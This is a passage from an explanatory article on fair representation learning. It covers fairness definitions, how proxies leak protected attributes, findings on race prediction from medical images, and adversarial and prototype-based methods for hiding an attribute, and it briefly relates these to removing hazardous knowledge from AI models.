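# Fair representation learning: leakage, proxies, impossibility results and their lessons for restricting what AI systems know

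## What a fair representation is meant to do

Fair representation learning is a branch of machine learning that re-encodes data about people so that nobody can infer a protected attribute, such as race, sex or age, from it, while the data stays useful for other purposes. It grew out of concern about automated decisions by banks, employers, hospitals and courts, whose statistical models learn from records that often carry the effects of past discrimination. Deleting the race column rarely solves the problem, because a model can still infer race from other columns, such as the postcode. Researchers therefore looked for a way to transform the whole record.

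In *Learning Fair Representations*, Zemel, Wu and colleagues (2013) set out the idea that still defines the field, an encoding that keeps as much information about each person as possible but removes any trace of whether that person belongs to the protected group. They wrote that such an encoding could "turn any classification algorithm into a fair classifier". Once the data had been cleaned, a lender, an insurer and an advertiser could each train any model on it without taking further steps to make the model fair.

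Later researchers kept that ambition. *Learning Adversarially Fair and Transferable Representations* (Madras, Creager and colleagues, 2018) considered third parties with unknown objectives. *The Frontiers of Fairness in Machine Learning* (Chouldechova and Roth, 2018) described cleaned data that other parties may in principle use "without any risk of disparate outcomes". *Impossibility results for fair representations* (Lechner, Ben-David and colleagues, 2021) then proved that no representation can guarantee this in general.

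### The credit bureau, the bank and the regulator

The promise makes most sense when one organisation holds the data and another uses it. *Provably Fair Representations* (McNamara, Ong and Williamson, 2017) describes three roles, using lending as an example. The data producer, a credit bureau, holds the raw records and cleans them. The data user, a bank, receives only the cleaned records and decides who gets a loan. The data regulator, a government authority, oversees the fairness of the arrangement.

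In this scheme, the bureau gives the regulator an upper limit on how unequal any decision based on the cleaned data could be, and gives the bank an estimate of how much accuracy it will lose by using that data. The bureau does not need to know who repaid past loans, which the bank may regard as a trade secret, so it can also clean the data once for several purposes. *Back to the Drawing Board for Fair Representation Learning* (Pouget, Jovanović and colleagues, 2024) places the same roles inside a single company, where the leadership sets the fairness rule, one team cleans the data and other teams build models on it. Without this arrangement, the leadership would have to audit every model that every team trains.

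A few symbols make the arrangement exact.

- X is what the bureau knows about an applicant, for example income, debts, postcode and payment history.
- A is the protected attribute. Here it takes two values, 0 and 1, for two groups of applicants. (Many papers write S instead.)
- Y is the task label, the thing the bank wants to predict: 1 if the applicant would repay, 0 if the applicant would default.
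- The encoder f is the function that the bureau applies to each record, and its output, Z = f(X), is the representation.
- Ŷ = g(Z) is the bank's decision, where g is the classifier that the bank trains on Z. A value of 1 means approval.

Imagine 2,000 applicants, 1,000 from each group. In group 0, 800 of them would repay; in group 1, 600 would. The base rate of a group is the share of its members whose true label is positive:

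P(Y = 1 | A = a)

The base rates here are 0.8 and 0.6. Much of the difficulty in defining and achieving fairness comes from gaps like this one.

### Three definitions of a fair decision

Demographic parity means that every group receives positive decisions at the same rate:

P(Ŷ = 1 | A = 0) = P(Ŷ = 1 | A = 1)

A bank that approves 700 applicants from each group satisfies demographic parity. But only 600 people in group 1 would repay, so at least 100 of the loans there go to people who will default, while in group 0 the bank turns away at least 100 people who would have repaid. Hardt, Price and Srebro object to demographic parity on this ground in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* (2016), since even a perfect predictor fails it when base rates differ. Following earlier work by Cynthia Dwork and colleagues, they add that a bank could satisfy it by choosing qualified applicants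 in one group and unqualified ones in the other, as long as it approves the same percentage of each group.

Their alternative is equalized odds, which compares only people with the same true label:

P(Ŷ = 1 | A = 0, Y = y) = P(Ŷ = 1 | A = 1, Y = y), for y = 0 and y = 1

Equalized odds requires every group to have the same true positive rate (the share of repayers who get a loan) and the same false positive rate (the share of defaulters who get one). Suppose the bank approves 90% of repayers and 20% of defaulters in both groups. This satisfies equalized odds but violates demographic parity, because the bank approves 760 people in group 0 and 620 in group 1. A perfect predictor also satisfies equalized odds. A weaker version, equal opportunity, requires only equal true positive rates. Both versions depend on Y being a sound record of who deserved what, and Hardt and colleagues warn that the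 measurement of Y may be biased.

Calibration within groups applies to scores rather than yes-or-no decisions. If R is the bureau's estimate of the chance that an applicant will repay, calibration requires, for every score v and every group a:

P(Y = 1 | R = v, A = a) = v

In each group, 70% of the applicants with a score of 0.7 should repay. If this fails, a bank has a reason to treat the same score differently depending on the applicant's group.

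The three definitions cannot always be satisfied together. *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2016) proved that calibration conflicts with a version of equalized odds for scores, in which repayers have the same average score in both groups and so do defaulters. The loan example shows why. Calibration makes each group's average score equal its base rate. Let r be the average score of repayers and d that of defaulters, the same in both groups. Then 0.8r + 0.2d = 0.8 and 0.6r + 0.4d = 0.6. The only solution is r = 1 and d = 0, so the score must separate repayers from defaulters without error. If the base rates were equal, the two equations would be identical and there would be no conflict.

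Kleinberg and colleagues recount the public dispute over COMPAS, a tool that estimates a criminal defendant's risk of reoffending. Critics showed that its errors fell unequally on black and white defendants, and defenders replied that its scores were calibrated for both groups. Both sides were right, and a regulator has to choose between equal error rates and calibration.

### Measuring what the representation gives away

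The definitions so far concern decisions. A representation hides A completely when it has the same distribution in every group, a condition called marginal invariance:

P(Z = z | A = 0) = P(Z = z | A = 1), for every z

If the cleaned records of the two groups look alike in this sense, any rule that the bank applies to Z alone will approve both groups at the same rate. Every such classifier therefore satisfies demographic parity, even one that a hostile bank designs, and this is the reasoning behind the promise of 2013. Class-conditional invariance requires the same match among people with the same task label, and it leads to equalized odds in the same way.

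Real encoders only come close, so researchers need a measure of how far they fall short. The usual one is mutual information:

I(Z; A) = Σ P(z, a) log [ P(z, a) / (P(z) P(a)) ]

The sum runs over all values of z and a (for continuous Z it becomes an integral). I(Z; A) is the average amount by which seeing Z reduces uncertainty about A, and it is zero exactly when Z and A are independent. *10 Years of Fair Representations* (Cerrato, Köppel and colleagues, 2024) uses mutual information to state the task as making I(Z; A) as small as possible while keeping I(Z; Y), the information about the task label, above a chosen level.

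Small values of I(Z; A) can mislead. Suppose the bureau passes on only Y, whether each applicant would in fact repay. I(Z; A) is then about 0.035 bits, out of the one bit that would identify the group with certainty. Yet someone who guesses "group 0" for every repayer and "group 1" for every defaulter is right 60% of the time, against 50% for blind guessing. The gap between those two figures is leakage, meaning that Z predicts A better than chance. It arises here only because the base rates differ, even though the bureau passed on nothing except Y.

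Zemel and colleagues checked their own method for leakage. Their encoder gives each person a probability of belonging to each of a set of prototypes, or typical profiles, and training pushes the two groups towards the same average probabilities. They tested it on 1,000 German bank customers, 45,222 people in a census file on income, and 147,473 patients. In the census data, with sex as the protected attribute, the average probabilities of men and women differed by at most 0.0027 on any prototype. They also trained a new classifier, now called a probe, to predict the protected attribute from the finished encoding. Its accuracy fell much closer to chance on all three datasets, although they noted that this result was specific to the kind of classifier they used.

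They also tested whether an encoding could be reused for a different task, by taking one trained with income as its task and using it to predict age. Compared with a model trained on the raw data, accuracy dropped by less than 7%, while the difference between the predictions for men and women shrank by more than 97%.

That is a good result, but it covers only one new task and one linear predictor, and the guarantee behind it is narrower than "any classification algorithm". In the age experiment, the new predictor received each person's full list of probabilities, and matching the averages of such lists protects only against linear classifiers. With two prototypes, for example, everyone in group 0 might have the probabilities (0.5, 0.5), while half of group 1 has (0.9, 0.1) and the other half has (0.1, 0.9). Both groups average (0.5, 0.5), but a rule that checks whether the first number is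 near 0.5 identifies everyone's group correctly.

### Fair decisions with the attribute in plain view

Papers on fair representations often pursue two goals at once. Cerrato and colleagues call them fair allocation, meaning that the final decisions are fair, and invariant representations, meaning that nobody can recover the sensitive attribute A from the representation Z. It is easy to mistake success at one for success at the other.

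A bank can make fair decisions without hiding any data. Suppose it receives the raw records, including the protected attribute A, and sets a separate cut-off score for each group so that it approves 700 applicants from each. Its decisions satisfy demographic parity exactly, even though the bank has to read A to know which cut-off to apply.

Hardt and colleagues used 301,536 American credit scores from 2003, with race as the protected attribute. They modelled a lender that makes money on borrowers with more than an 82% chance of avoiding default, and calculated how much of the maximum profit it would keep under different rules.

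| Rule | Share of maximum profit |
|---|---|
| One cut-off for everyone (race-blind) | 99.3% |
| Equal opportunity | 92.8% |
| Equalized odds | 80.2% |
| Demographic parity | 69.8% |

The lender meets each of the last three rules by adjusting the cut-offs by race, with some randomness for equalized odds. Under the race-blind rule, among applicants who would not have defaulted, black applicants found it much harder to qualify than others did. So a lender that used race openly could treat the groups more equally, by these definitions, than one that ignored it.

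Hiding the attribute does not guarantee every kind of fairness. If Z reveals nothing about A, the bank approves both groups at the same rate, which is demographic parity. Equalized odds requires the true and false positive rates to be the same in both groups. When base rates differ, as they do here (0.8 and 0.6), both conditions can hold only if the bank approves repayers and defaulters equally often, which makes its decisions useless.

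In *Costs and Benefits of Fair Representation Learning*, McNamara, Ong and Williamson (2019) argue that the reason to hide the attribute is that the regulator may not trust the bank. If the regulator trusts the bank with A, the bank can balance accuracy and fairness directly, and cleaning the data first can only leave it with the same trade-off or a worse one. They call the difference the cost of mistrust. Cleaning helps when the bank may be indifferent to fairness or want to discriminate, because it restricts what the bank can do. Cerrato and colleagues reach a similar view after surveying ten years of work. They conclude that better-understood methods may be preferable if fair allocation is the only goal, but that only fair representations let one party clean data for another.

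Pouget and colleagues observe, however, that most papers judge a representation on a single task, often the one used to train the encoder. On such a test, the bureau could replace Z with one bit, the bank's own decision, without changing any reported figure for accuracy or fairness. That bit would be useless to an insurer or anyone else with a different question. A method can therefore do well on these tests without being any use for the purpose that Zemel's group had in mind.

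The same record matters to people who want AI models not to know certain things. A developer may want a language model to lack the knowledge needed to make a pathogen more dangerous but still be good at the rest of biology. Like the credit bureau, the developer is trying to remove one kind of information and keep everything else, often before giving the result to users whose aims are unknown. Fairness researchers have worked on this problem since 2013, in cases small enough to measure how much of the unwanted information remained.

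## How proxies carry an attribute that was left out

The simplest way to keep a protected attribute out of a decision is to delete the column that records it, an approach known as fairness through unawareness. In the loan example, the credit bureau would delete A and send the bank everything else. Two applicants whose remaining records are identical would then get the same decision, whatever their groups. But the remaining columns can keep I(X; A) high, and a representation Z computed from them can also leak A.

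Some of these proxies, or stand-ins for A, are easy to spot, such as the postcode or an entry that lists someone as a wife, and the bureau could delete columns like these too. It will have more trouble with proxies that are each too weak to notice on their own.

### How weak proxies add up

Suppose that applicants are split evenly between groups 0 and 1, and that each record has n yes/no features. Each feature matches A 60% of the time in each group, so 60% of group 1 have a "yes" and 60% of group 0 have a "no". Suppose also that the features are independent within each group, so once the group is known, one feature does not help to predict another.

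A single feature of this kind carries only about 0.029 bits of information about A. To combine the features, count how many point to each group and guess the group with the majority. When n is odd, the guess is right whenever more than half of the features match A:

P(correct) = Σ C(n, k) × 0.6^k × 0.4^(n − k), summed over k from (n + 1)/2 to n

Here C(n, k) is the number of ways to pick k features out of n. With three features, all three match with probability 0.216 and exactly two match with probability 0.432, so the guess is right 64.8% of the time.

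| Number of features | Correct guesses |
|---|---|
| 1 | 60% |
| 3 | 65% |
| 11 | 75% |
| 51 | 93% |
| 101 | 98% |

Accuracy rises with more features because the right group's average lead grows faster than its standard deviation. With 11 features, the right group leads by 2.2 votes on average, with a standard deviation of 3.2, so chance often puts the wrong group ahead. With 101 features, the average lead is 20.2 votes and the standard deviation is 9.8.

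Deleting proxies is therefore a poor defence. If the bureau removes 50 of the 101 features, the other 51 still identify the group 93% of the time.

Real features are rarely independent. Income and rent rise together, for example, and fifty copies of one feature predict no better than one. Accuracy on real records therefore rises more slowly as features are added, and may level off early. But a trained model can give stronger proxies more weight and use combinations of features that a simple count would miss.

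Medical records can carry information about patients' age even after age itself is removed. In *Overlearning Reveals Sensitive Attributes*, Song and Shmatikov (2019) used the records of more than 55,000 patients, reduced to 112 yes/no features that excluded age. They trained a neural network to predict whether a patient's Charlson index, an estimate of mortality risk, was above zero. A probe on the network's representation then identified the correct one of nine age bands for 32.5% of patients, compared with 16.0% for always guessing the most common band. Some of that leakage comes from the task itself, since older patients tend to have higher mortality risk. In *Bias in vital signs?*, Velichkovska, Gjoreski and colleagues (2025) report that models can learn patients' race or ethnicity from vital signs alone, so even a few routine measurements can be enough for a proxy.

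A representation can also reveal a withheld attribute when it is not trained for any task. *SOMnibus* (Bingham, Arussy and Aran, 2026) removed age and income from two large datasets, the World Values Survey and an American census file, and then trained self-organising maps, which place similar records close together on a grid. The order of people along the map followed the withheld attribute with a Spearman correlation of up to 0.85, where 1 is complete agreement and 0 is no relationship. Two more common methods, PCA and UMAP, typically stayed below 0.23 on the same data. An auditor who looked only at a PCA plot might have concluded that deleting the column had removed the information.

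### Networks that learn more than their task

Song and Shmatikov found that networks that sort faces by gender also retain a good deal of information about race, even though the task does not obviously require it. They called this overlearning.

The main example used about 23,000 face photographs, shrunk to 50 by 50 pixels. A small network learned to predict gender from them with 90% accuracy. A probe trained on the network's last layer before the output then predicted race correctly 62.2% of the time, compared with 42.5% for always guessing the most common race. Tests on other tasks gave similar results.

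| Training task | Attribute the probe predicts | Guessing | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gender, from a face | Race | 42.5% | 62.2% |
| Gender, from a face (second dataset) | Which of 500 people | 1.4% | 33.7% |
| Indoors or outdoors, from a photograph | Which of 365 kinds of scene | 1.4% | 31.0% |
| Age of the author, from a tweet | Which of 151 authors | 6.9% | 38.5% |
| Score, from a Yelp review | Which of 137 authors | 15.9% | 33.1% |

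In the loan example, passing on Y leaked A because the base rates differed. But in the face dataset, gender and race were almost unrelated, with a Cramér's V of 0.035 on a scale from 0 (no association) to 1 (perfect association). The race information in Z must therefore have come from something in the picture other than gender.

Song and Shmatikov then trained the gender network on faces of only one race, so it had no differences between races to learn from. They ran the finished network on faces of four races and trained a probe as before. The probe identified race with 62.0% accuracy when the network was trained on only White or only Black faces, 60.9% for only Asian faces and 60.8% for only Indian faces, close to the original 62.2%.

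A network trained for one task probably leaks other attributes because it builds its answer from general-purpose features. Song and Shmatikov compared a network trained on gender with one trained on race and found that their early layers learned very similar features early in training. Edges, shading and the shapes of facial features are useful for both tasks. They conjecture that varied training data pushes a network towards such general features, and suggest that there may be no set of features that determines gender accurately but not race or identity. If so, a developer cannot prevent the leakage by choosing a harmless task. Song and Shmatikov also tried to suppress the attributes during training, with limited success.

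### Race in X-rays

Medical images became the best-known case because radiologists widely believed that they could not tell a patient's race from a scan, and that most imaging tasks had nothing to do with race. In *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging*, Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues (2022) tested whether a network could tell race from scans.

Researchers trained neural networks to predict patients' self-reported race, using three chest X-ray collections covering about 209,000 patients, as well as smaller sets of CT scans, mammograms and X-rays of hands and necks. They measured performance by AUC, the probability that a model gives a randomly chosen member of a group a higher score than a randomly chosen non-member. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. On chest X-rays, the AUC for recognising Black patients was between 0.94 and 0.99. It was still 0.96 to 0.98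 when a network trained on one collection was tested on another. The AUC on mammograms was lower, at 0.81.

Gichoya and colleagues spent most of the study looking for the cause. They first checked whether an ordinary proxy, such as body build or illness, could explain the result.

- Body-mass index alone predicted race with an AUC of 0.55, and the diagnoses attached to the images reached at most 0.61.
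- Age, sex, disease and body build together reached 0.65, far below the 0.95 or more that the networks achieved from the images.
- Among patients with no disease finding, the networks did about as well as among all patients.
- Clipping the brightest pixels, to remove information about bone density, left the AUC for Black patients at 0.96 in one collection and 0.94 in another.

The team then degraded the images to locate the signal. Networks could still recognise race after a filter had removed all but the fine texture, when the team's radiologists could not tell that the picture was an X-ray. Some signal remained in images of only 4 by 4 pixels. When the team cut each image into nine squares, removing any one made little difference, and a single square was usually enough for almost the same performance. Networks trained on images from a single hospital or a single type of machine also performed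 well.

Many overlapping weak proxies would be expected to produce a signal that is everywhere and survives the loss of any one part, though these tests do not prove that explanation. The tests also do not rule out the candidate proxies as completely as the paper's abstract suggests when it says recognition is "not due to proxies". For example, body-mass index is a single number, so testing it does not rule out the more detailed information about body shape in an X-ray. The tests show that no measured factor was sufficient by itself, and Gichoya and colleagues accept that a combination of these and other factors could be partly responsible.

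Later studies have found partial explanations, many of which involve how the images were made. Burns, Zaiman and colleagues (2023), in *Ability of artificial intelligence to identify self-reported race in chest x-ray*, discarded the picture and kept only a count of the pixels in each shade of grey. According to Sutariya and Petersen (2026), in *The Impact of Preprocessing Methods on Racial Encoding and Model Robustness*, those counts were enough to identify race, and other work has shown that the patient's position during the X-ray contributes a great deal. *RadDiff* (2026) likewise attributes race prediction from chest X-rays largely to non-biological confounders. In heart MRI scans, *An investigation into the causes of race bias* (2024) found most of the difference outside the heart.

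Race was harder to predict from heart ultrasound. In *Confounders mediate AI prediction of demographics in medical imaging*, Duffy, Clarke and colleagues (2022) could predict age and sex accurately across institutions, but their race predictions were weaker and transferred poorly. The networks seemed to predict race indirectly, from conditions more common in some groups. Together, these studies make it unlikely that a single hidden biological marker explains the results, but nobody has fully explained the signal in chest X-rays.

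### Whether a diagnostic model uses what it encodes

In their main experiments, Gichoya and colleagues trained networks on race labels and showed that race can be inferred from the image. A hospital would be more concerned that a network trained to find disease might also learn to detect race and use it as a shortcut, meaning a correlation that holds in the training data but has no clinical basis.

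Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization*, trained 3,456 models on chest X-rays from a Boston hospital. The models covered four diagnostic tasks, four protected attributes (age, race, sex, and sex combined with race), six training methods and a range of settings. To measure how strongly each model encoded the protected attributes, they froze it and trained a probe on its representation. They measured unfairness by comparing how often the model missed disease in different groups. The standard models encoded all four attributes, and their rates of missed disease differed by as much as 30 percentage points between young and old patients.

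Across models that looked for signs of an enlarged heart, the age gap tended to be larger when a probe could predict age better, with a correlation of 0.81. The correlation was 0.71 for race and fluid around the lungs, and 0.59 for sex and collapsed lungs. Yang and colleagues conclude that the models do use demographic shortcuts. In *Detecting shortcut learning for fair medical AI using shortcut testing*, Brown, Tomasev and colleagues (2023) had already built a test on the same reasoning. If a model relies on an attribute, its unfairness should change with how strongly it encodes that attribute.

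The correlation is good evidence that encoding and unfairness are connected, but it doesn't show how. Yang and colleagues note that a model may encode an attribute without using it. When a probe succeeds, at least three situations are possible.

**The attribute causes the useful features.** Sex affects breast cancer risk, and age enlarges the heart. A model that ignored these effects would make worse diagnoses.

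**The attribute only correlates with the useful features.** Race may be linked to a disease through poverty, or to the look of an image through the machine that took it. The model can rely on the correlated feature, but the link may differ in another hospital or ten years later.

The model encodes the attribute in Z, but its final step does not use it.

A probe's result depends only on how the representation Z and the attribute A vary together, so it cannot show why they are related. Suppose two groups are equal in size, and a feature of Z is present in 60% of one and 40% of the other. A probe that relies only on this feature will be right 60% of the time, whether group membership produces the feature or a hospital happens to scan the two groups on different machines.

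The probe also doesn't measure how the model uses Z. Let Z consist of two independent numbers, z₁ and z₂, with the same normal distribution centered on zero. Suppose the model predicts disease when z₁ + z₂ is positive, and a patient belongs to group 1 when z₁ − z₂ is positive. A probe can learn to compute z₁ − z₂ and so identify every patient's group. But the sum and difference of two such numbers are independent, so the model's prediction is unrelated to the group. If the model instead predicts disease when z₁ alone is positive, its predictions do depend on the group, even though Z and the probe's perfect score are unchanged.

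Glocker, Jones and colleagues (2023), in *Algorithmic encoding of protected characteristics in chest X-ray disease detection models*, made this argument with a similar example and then showed how much it matters in practice. They froze four networks of the same type, each with a different training history, and trained a probe on each to predict race from Stanford chest X-rays. The figures are AUCs.

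| History of the network | White | Asian | Black |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disease detection, all patients | 0.78 | 0.80 | 0.78 |
| Disease detection, White patients only | 0.77 | 0.79 | 0.79 |
| Everyday photographs, no medical images | 0.77 | 0.79 | 0.78 |
| No training, random weights | 0.70 | 0.75 | 0.67 |

The network trained on everyday photographs had never seen an X-ray, so it cannot have learned to use race in diagnosis, yet a probe could predict race from its representations about as well as from those of the disease networks. A probe could recover a good part of the signal even from a network with random weights. This matters for the face experiments too, because Song and Shmatikov compared their probe with guessing, and a probe on an untrained network might have had some of the same advantage. Their finding that Z leaks race still holds, but less of the leak may be due to learning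 than the word "overlearning" implies.

Glocker and colleagues then tested whether the disease networks treated groups differently. On a test set rebalanced for race, age and disease rates, the differences between racial groups in who received a "no finding" result largely disappeared. A gap remained for fluid around the lungs, where the Stanford model caught 72% of cases in Black patients and 78% in White patients. The team found no strong evidence that race information drove the predictions, but warned that their methods could miss weak effects. Sutariya and Petersen interpreted this work as showing that the networks made little or no use of race as a shortcut.

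A more direct test is to remove the attribute and see whether the diagnosis gets worse. Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026) did this in *Encoding Versus Linear Use of Patient Characteristics in Chest X-Ray Foundation Models*, using 230,697 X-rays, six pretrained networks and 24 patient characteristics. For each characteristic, they subtracted from Z the part that a linear formula could predict from that characteristic, retrained a linear classifier for each of ten findings, and recorded the loss in AUC.

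| Characteristic | Probe's AUC | Average loss in diagnostic AUC after removal |
|---|---|---|
| Sex | 0.942 | under 0.001 |
| Race (Black or White) | 0.83 | 0.0015 |
| Heart failure | 0.774 | 0.018 |

Sex was the easiest characteristic to read from the networks, but removing it made almost no difference. Removing heart failure, which was harder to read, made the most difference. Diagnoses tended to depend more on the characteristics they were more strongly associated with in the patient records. The strength of this association explained about half of the variation in dependence, and how easily a probe could read the characteristic explained very little more.

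This does not refute Yang and colleagues. Kim's team used frozen general-purpose networks with a simple classifier on top, whereas Yang's models were trained end to end for diagnosis and had more opportunity to develop shortcuts. Kim's team also removed sex and race only linearly. A more flexible probe could still recover sex with an AUC of 0.97 and race with an AUC of 0.91, so a more flexible classifier might have used them. A test of this kind can show that a classifier depends on a characteristic, but not whether the characteristic causes the disease or only correlates with it. To determine that, researchers need to know how the data came about, for example who was sent for a scan and on which machine.

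Some encoding of the attribute is unavoidable, as the leak through Y in the loan example showed. Parikh, Petersen and colleagues (2026), in *Is Invariance All You Need for Algorithmic Fairness?*, point out that the same happens when a disease looks different in one group. They removed some positive cases to widen the difference in base rates, then trained ordinary models on five tabular datasets and two chest X-ray tasks without giving them the protected attribute. Probes recovered the attribute with AUCs from 0.63, on Taiwanese credit data, to 0.98, on the X-rays. They judged that all of these models encoded the attribute more strongly than accurate prediction required, so at least some of that encoding could be removed without harming the task.

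## Training a network to hide an attribute

If ordinary models encode the protected attribute more strongly than their tasks require, as Parikh's team found, a different way of training should be able to take some of it out. Since 2013 researchers have developed six main families of methods for this. All of them train the encoder f on records that include A, and most follow the same pattern:

minimize L_task + λ × L_hide

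L_task measures what Z fails to preserve, for example through the error in predicting Y or reconstructing X. L_hide measures how strongly Z depends on A. The families differ mainly in how they measure that dependence. The credit bureau chooses the trade-off weight λ before training.

### The trade-off weight

Suppose that L_task is the uncertainty about Y that remains after seeing Z, in bits, and that L_hide is I(Z; A). Suppose also, for simplicity, that an applicant's record settles both Y and A. The bureau could then choose among these representations:

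| What the bureau passes on | L_task | L_hide |
|---|---|---|
| The full record | 0 | 1 |
| Y alone | 0 | 0.035 |
| The same constant for everyone | 0.881 | 0 |

With λ = 0, the objective doesn't penalise leakage, so the full record and Y alone are tied and the result is an ordinary network. With any positive λ, Y alone scores better than the full record. Once λ passes about 25 (0.881 / 0.035), the constant scores better than Y alone as well. The constant hides A perfectly, but the bank can no longer tell applicants apart and can only approve everyone, no one or a random selection.

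Cerrato and colleagues write the objective as (1 − γ) × L_task + γ × L_hide, with γ between 0 and 1. This is the same trade-off on another scale, since λ = γ / (1 − γ). A γ of 0.5 corresponds to λ = 1, and a γ of 0.9 to λ = 9. At γ = 1, the objective contains only L_hide.

Researchers rarely aim for that end of the scale because, as *Controllable Guarantees for Fair Outcomes* points out, full independence from A can greatly reduce accuracy when A is correlated with the target. The amount of leakage at a given λ depends on the data and on how the method measures dependence, so in practice researchers train the model at many values of λ and compare the results.

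### Prototypes

Zemel and colleagues describe each person by closeness to K prototypes, which are points v₁ to v_K in the same space as the records. The encoder turns the distances d into probabilities:

P(k | x) = exp(−d(x, v_k)) / Σ_j exp(−d(x, v_j))

An applicant at distance 1 from one prototype and distance 2 from another gets the probabilities 0.73 and 0.27, which make up the representation Z. Averaging the prototypes with these weights gives an approximate copy of the applicant's record. Each prototype also has a learned chance of repayment, and averaging those chances with the same weights gives a prediction of Y. If the two chances are 0.9 and 0.3, the applicant's predicted chance is 0.74.

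Training moves the prototypes and adjusts their repayment chances to minimize a loss with three parts:

L = λ_Z L_Z + λ_X L_X + λ_Y L_Y

- L_Z is the difference between the two groups' average probabilities for each prototype, added up over all prototypes.
- L_X is the squared difference between each record and its approximate copy.
- L_Y is the log loss of the prediction, which is large when the model gives a low probability to the true label.

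Zemel's group fixed λ_X at 0.01, tried values from 0.1 to 10 for the other two weights, and also tried λ_Z = 0. A standard optimizer minimizes the sum at once, which makes the method simple to train. The method assumes that a modest number of typical profiles can describe people well enough. Because L_Z compares only averages, it protects only against linear classifiers, as the example with two prototypes showed.

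The distance formula can also weight features differently for each group. The encoder then needs A as an input for every new person. In the census data, the weight on "never married" differed most between men and women.

### Adversarial training

*Censoring Representations with an Adversary* (Edwards and Storkey, 2015) replaced the comparison of averages with a second neural network, the adversary, which learns to predict A from Z during training. The adversary's success measures how much Z depends on A. The objective combines four networks: the encoder f, a predictor g for the task label, a decoder k that reconstructs the record, and the adversary h.

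min over f, g, k and max over h of: α L_Y(g(Z), Y) + β L_X(k(Z), X) − λ L_A(h(Z), A)

L_A is the adversary's log loss in predicting A. It has a minus sign in the objective, so maximizing over h makes the adversary as accurate as possible, while minimizing over f changes Z so that the adversary predicts badly. Edwards and Storkey note that a constant Z would be enough to hide A, so the other two terms are essential.

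Ideally, the adversary would reach its best performance after every change to the encoder, but that would take too long. Edwards and Storkey instead use one small batch of records to update the encoder, predictor and decoder, and the next to update the adversary. Keeping the two sides in balance is difficult. The encoder gets only a weak training signal if the adversary is too good, and an uninformative one if the adversary is too poor. They sometimes got better results by pausing the adversary's training when its accuracy rose above a threshold such as 90%, and pausing the encoder's training when the adversary's accuracy fell below a threshold such as 60%.

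### Gradient reversal, one step at a time

Gradient reversal allows all the networks to be trained in one pass. It comes from domain adaptation, which means training a model on one kind of data, such as book reviews, to use it on another, such as reviews of kitchen appliances. In this example, the attribute to hide is which collection a review comes from. *Unsupervised Domain Adaptation by Backpropagation* (2014) described the technique, and *Domain-Adversarial Training of Neural Networks* (Ganin, Ustinova and colleagues, 2015) developed it further.

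Neural networks learn by backpropagation. The algorithm works backwards from the loss to find its gradient, meaning how much the loss would change with a small change in each weight. Training then moves each weight in the direction that lowers the loss. A gradient reversal layer sits between the encoder and the adversary. On the way forward it passes Z on unchanged. On the way back it multiplies the gradient by −λ. The adversary's own weights therefore move so as to predict A better, and the encoder's weights move so as to make that prediction worse. With a learning rate μ, which sets the size of each step, the update for an encoder weight w is:

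w ← w − μ × (∂L_Y/∂w − λ × ∂L_A/∂w)

A toy network with three weights shows one full step. The encoder computes z = w × x. The predictor estimates the chance of repayment as σ(v × z), and the adversary estimates the chance that the applicant is in group 1 as σ(u × z), where σ(t) = 1 / (1 + e^(−t)) turns any number into a probability. At the start, w = 1, v = 1 and u = −0.5, so a high z predicts both repayment and group 0. The applicant has x = 1, belongs to group 0 and would repay. Let μ = 0.1 and λ = 1.

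1. The forward pass gives z = 1, a 73% chance of repayment and a 38% chance of group 1.
2. The predictor's gradient is 0.73 − 1 = −0.27, so v rises to 1.027 and the predictor becomes more confident that this applicant will repay.
3. The adversary's gradient is 0.38 − 0 = 0.38, so u falls to −0.538 and the adversary gets better at recognising group 0.
4. Two gradients reach the encoder. The one from the predictor is −0.269. The one from the adversary is −0.189, which the reversal layer turns into +0.189. They add up to −0.080, so w rises to 1.008.

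Without the adversary, w would have risen to 1.027. With λ = 2, the sum in the last step would be +0.109 and w would fall to 0.989. That change would hide the group better but make the repayment prediction worse.

An untrained adversary gives a noisy signal, so in their image experiments Ganin and colleagues raised λ gradually from 0 to 1. λ reached 0.46 after a tenth of training and 0.99 by halfway. The theory behind their method requires the adversary to be at least as flexible as the classifier that predicts the task label from Z.

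### Fitting the adversary to a definition of fairness

Log loss can be a poor guide when one group is much larger. If 90% of the records come from group 0, an adversary that always answers "group 0" is right 90% of the time without using Z. Madras and colleagues therefore average the adversary's errors within each group before adding them:

score = 1 − (average error in group 0 + average error in group 1)

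An adversary that always gives the same answer scores 0, and a perfect one scores 1. The best possible adversary's score is also an upper limit on the demographic parity gap of any classifier that uses Z. Suppose the bank uses Z to approve 70% of group 0 and 50% of group 1. An adversary can guess "group 0" for everyone approved and "group 1" for everyone else. It is wrong about 30% of group 0 and 50% of group 1, so it scores 0.2, which equals the gap in approval rates. The best possible adversary scores at least as high, and the same argument holds for any other classifier that uses Z. For equalized odds, the adversary also takes Y as an input, and the averages run over the four combinations of group and task label.

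The limit holds only for the best possible adversary, which training may not find. *Adversarial Learned Fair Representations using Dampening and Stacking* (2022), which added a dampening step to stabilize training, warns that a strong adversary may still find information about the attribute that a weak one missed.

Madras and colleagues also showed why the reconstruction term matters when other parties will reuse Z. Without it, training tends to remove everything irrelevant to the original label, including information another user might need. For their tests of reuse, they gave reconstruction a weight of 1 and found that dropping the original prediction task worked better. They trained an encoder on health records to hide whether patients were over 70, then used it for ten new predictions about medical conditions. Its results were fairer by equalized odds than those of four alternatives on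 seven of the ten. One alternative, whose adversary had access only to the original task's predictions and labels, did about as well as an ordinary fairness penalty. An adversary that works on Z itself can detect information that the original prediction does not use but a later one might.

### Matching the groups' distributions

An adversary changes during training, so some researchers prefer a fixed formula for the difference between groups. *The Variational Fair Autoencoder* (Louizos, Swersky and colleagues, 2015) builds such a formula into a variational autoencoder. In this kind of network, the encoder turns each record into a mean and a spread, then draws Z at random from the corresponding normal distribution. A decoder reconstructs the record from Z.

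Here both the encoder and the decoder take A as an input. Since the decoder already has A, Z does not need to carry it for the reconstruction to succeed. Leaving out the terms for the task label, training maximizes:

E[log p(X | Z, A)] − KL(q(Z | X, A) ‖ p(Z)) − β × MMD

The first term rewards good reconstruction. The second uses the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one distribution is from another, to keep each person's Z close to a standard normal distribution. That is not always enough. When A is correlated with Y, information about A can return along with the information needed to predict Y. The third term, maximum mean discrepancy, penalizes what is left:

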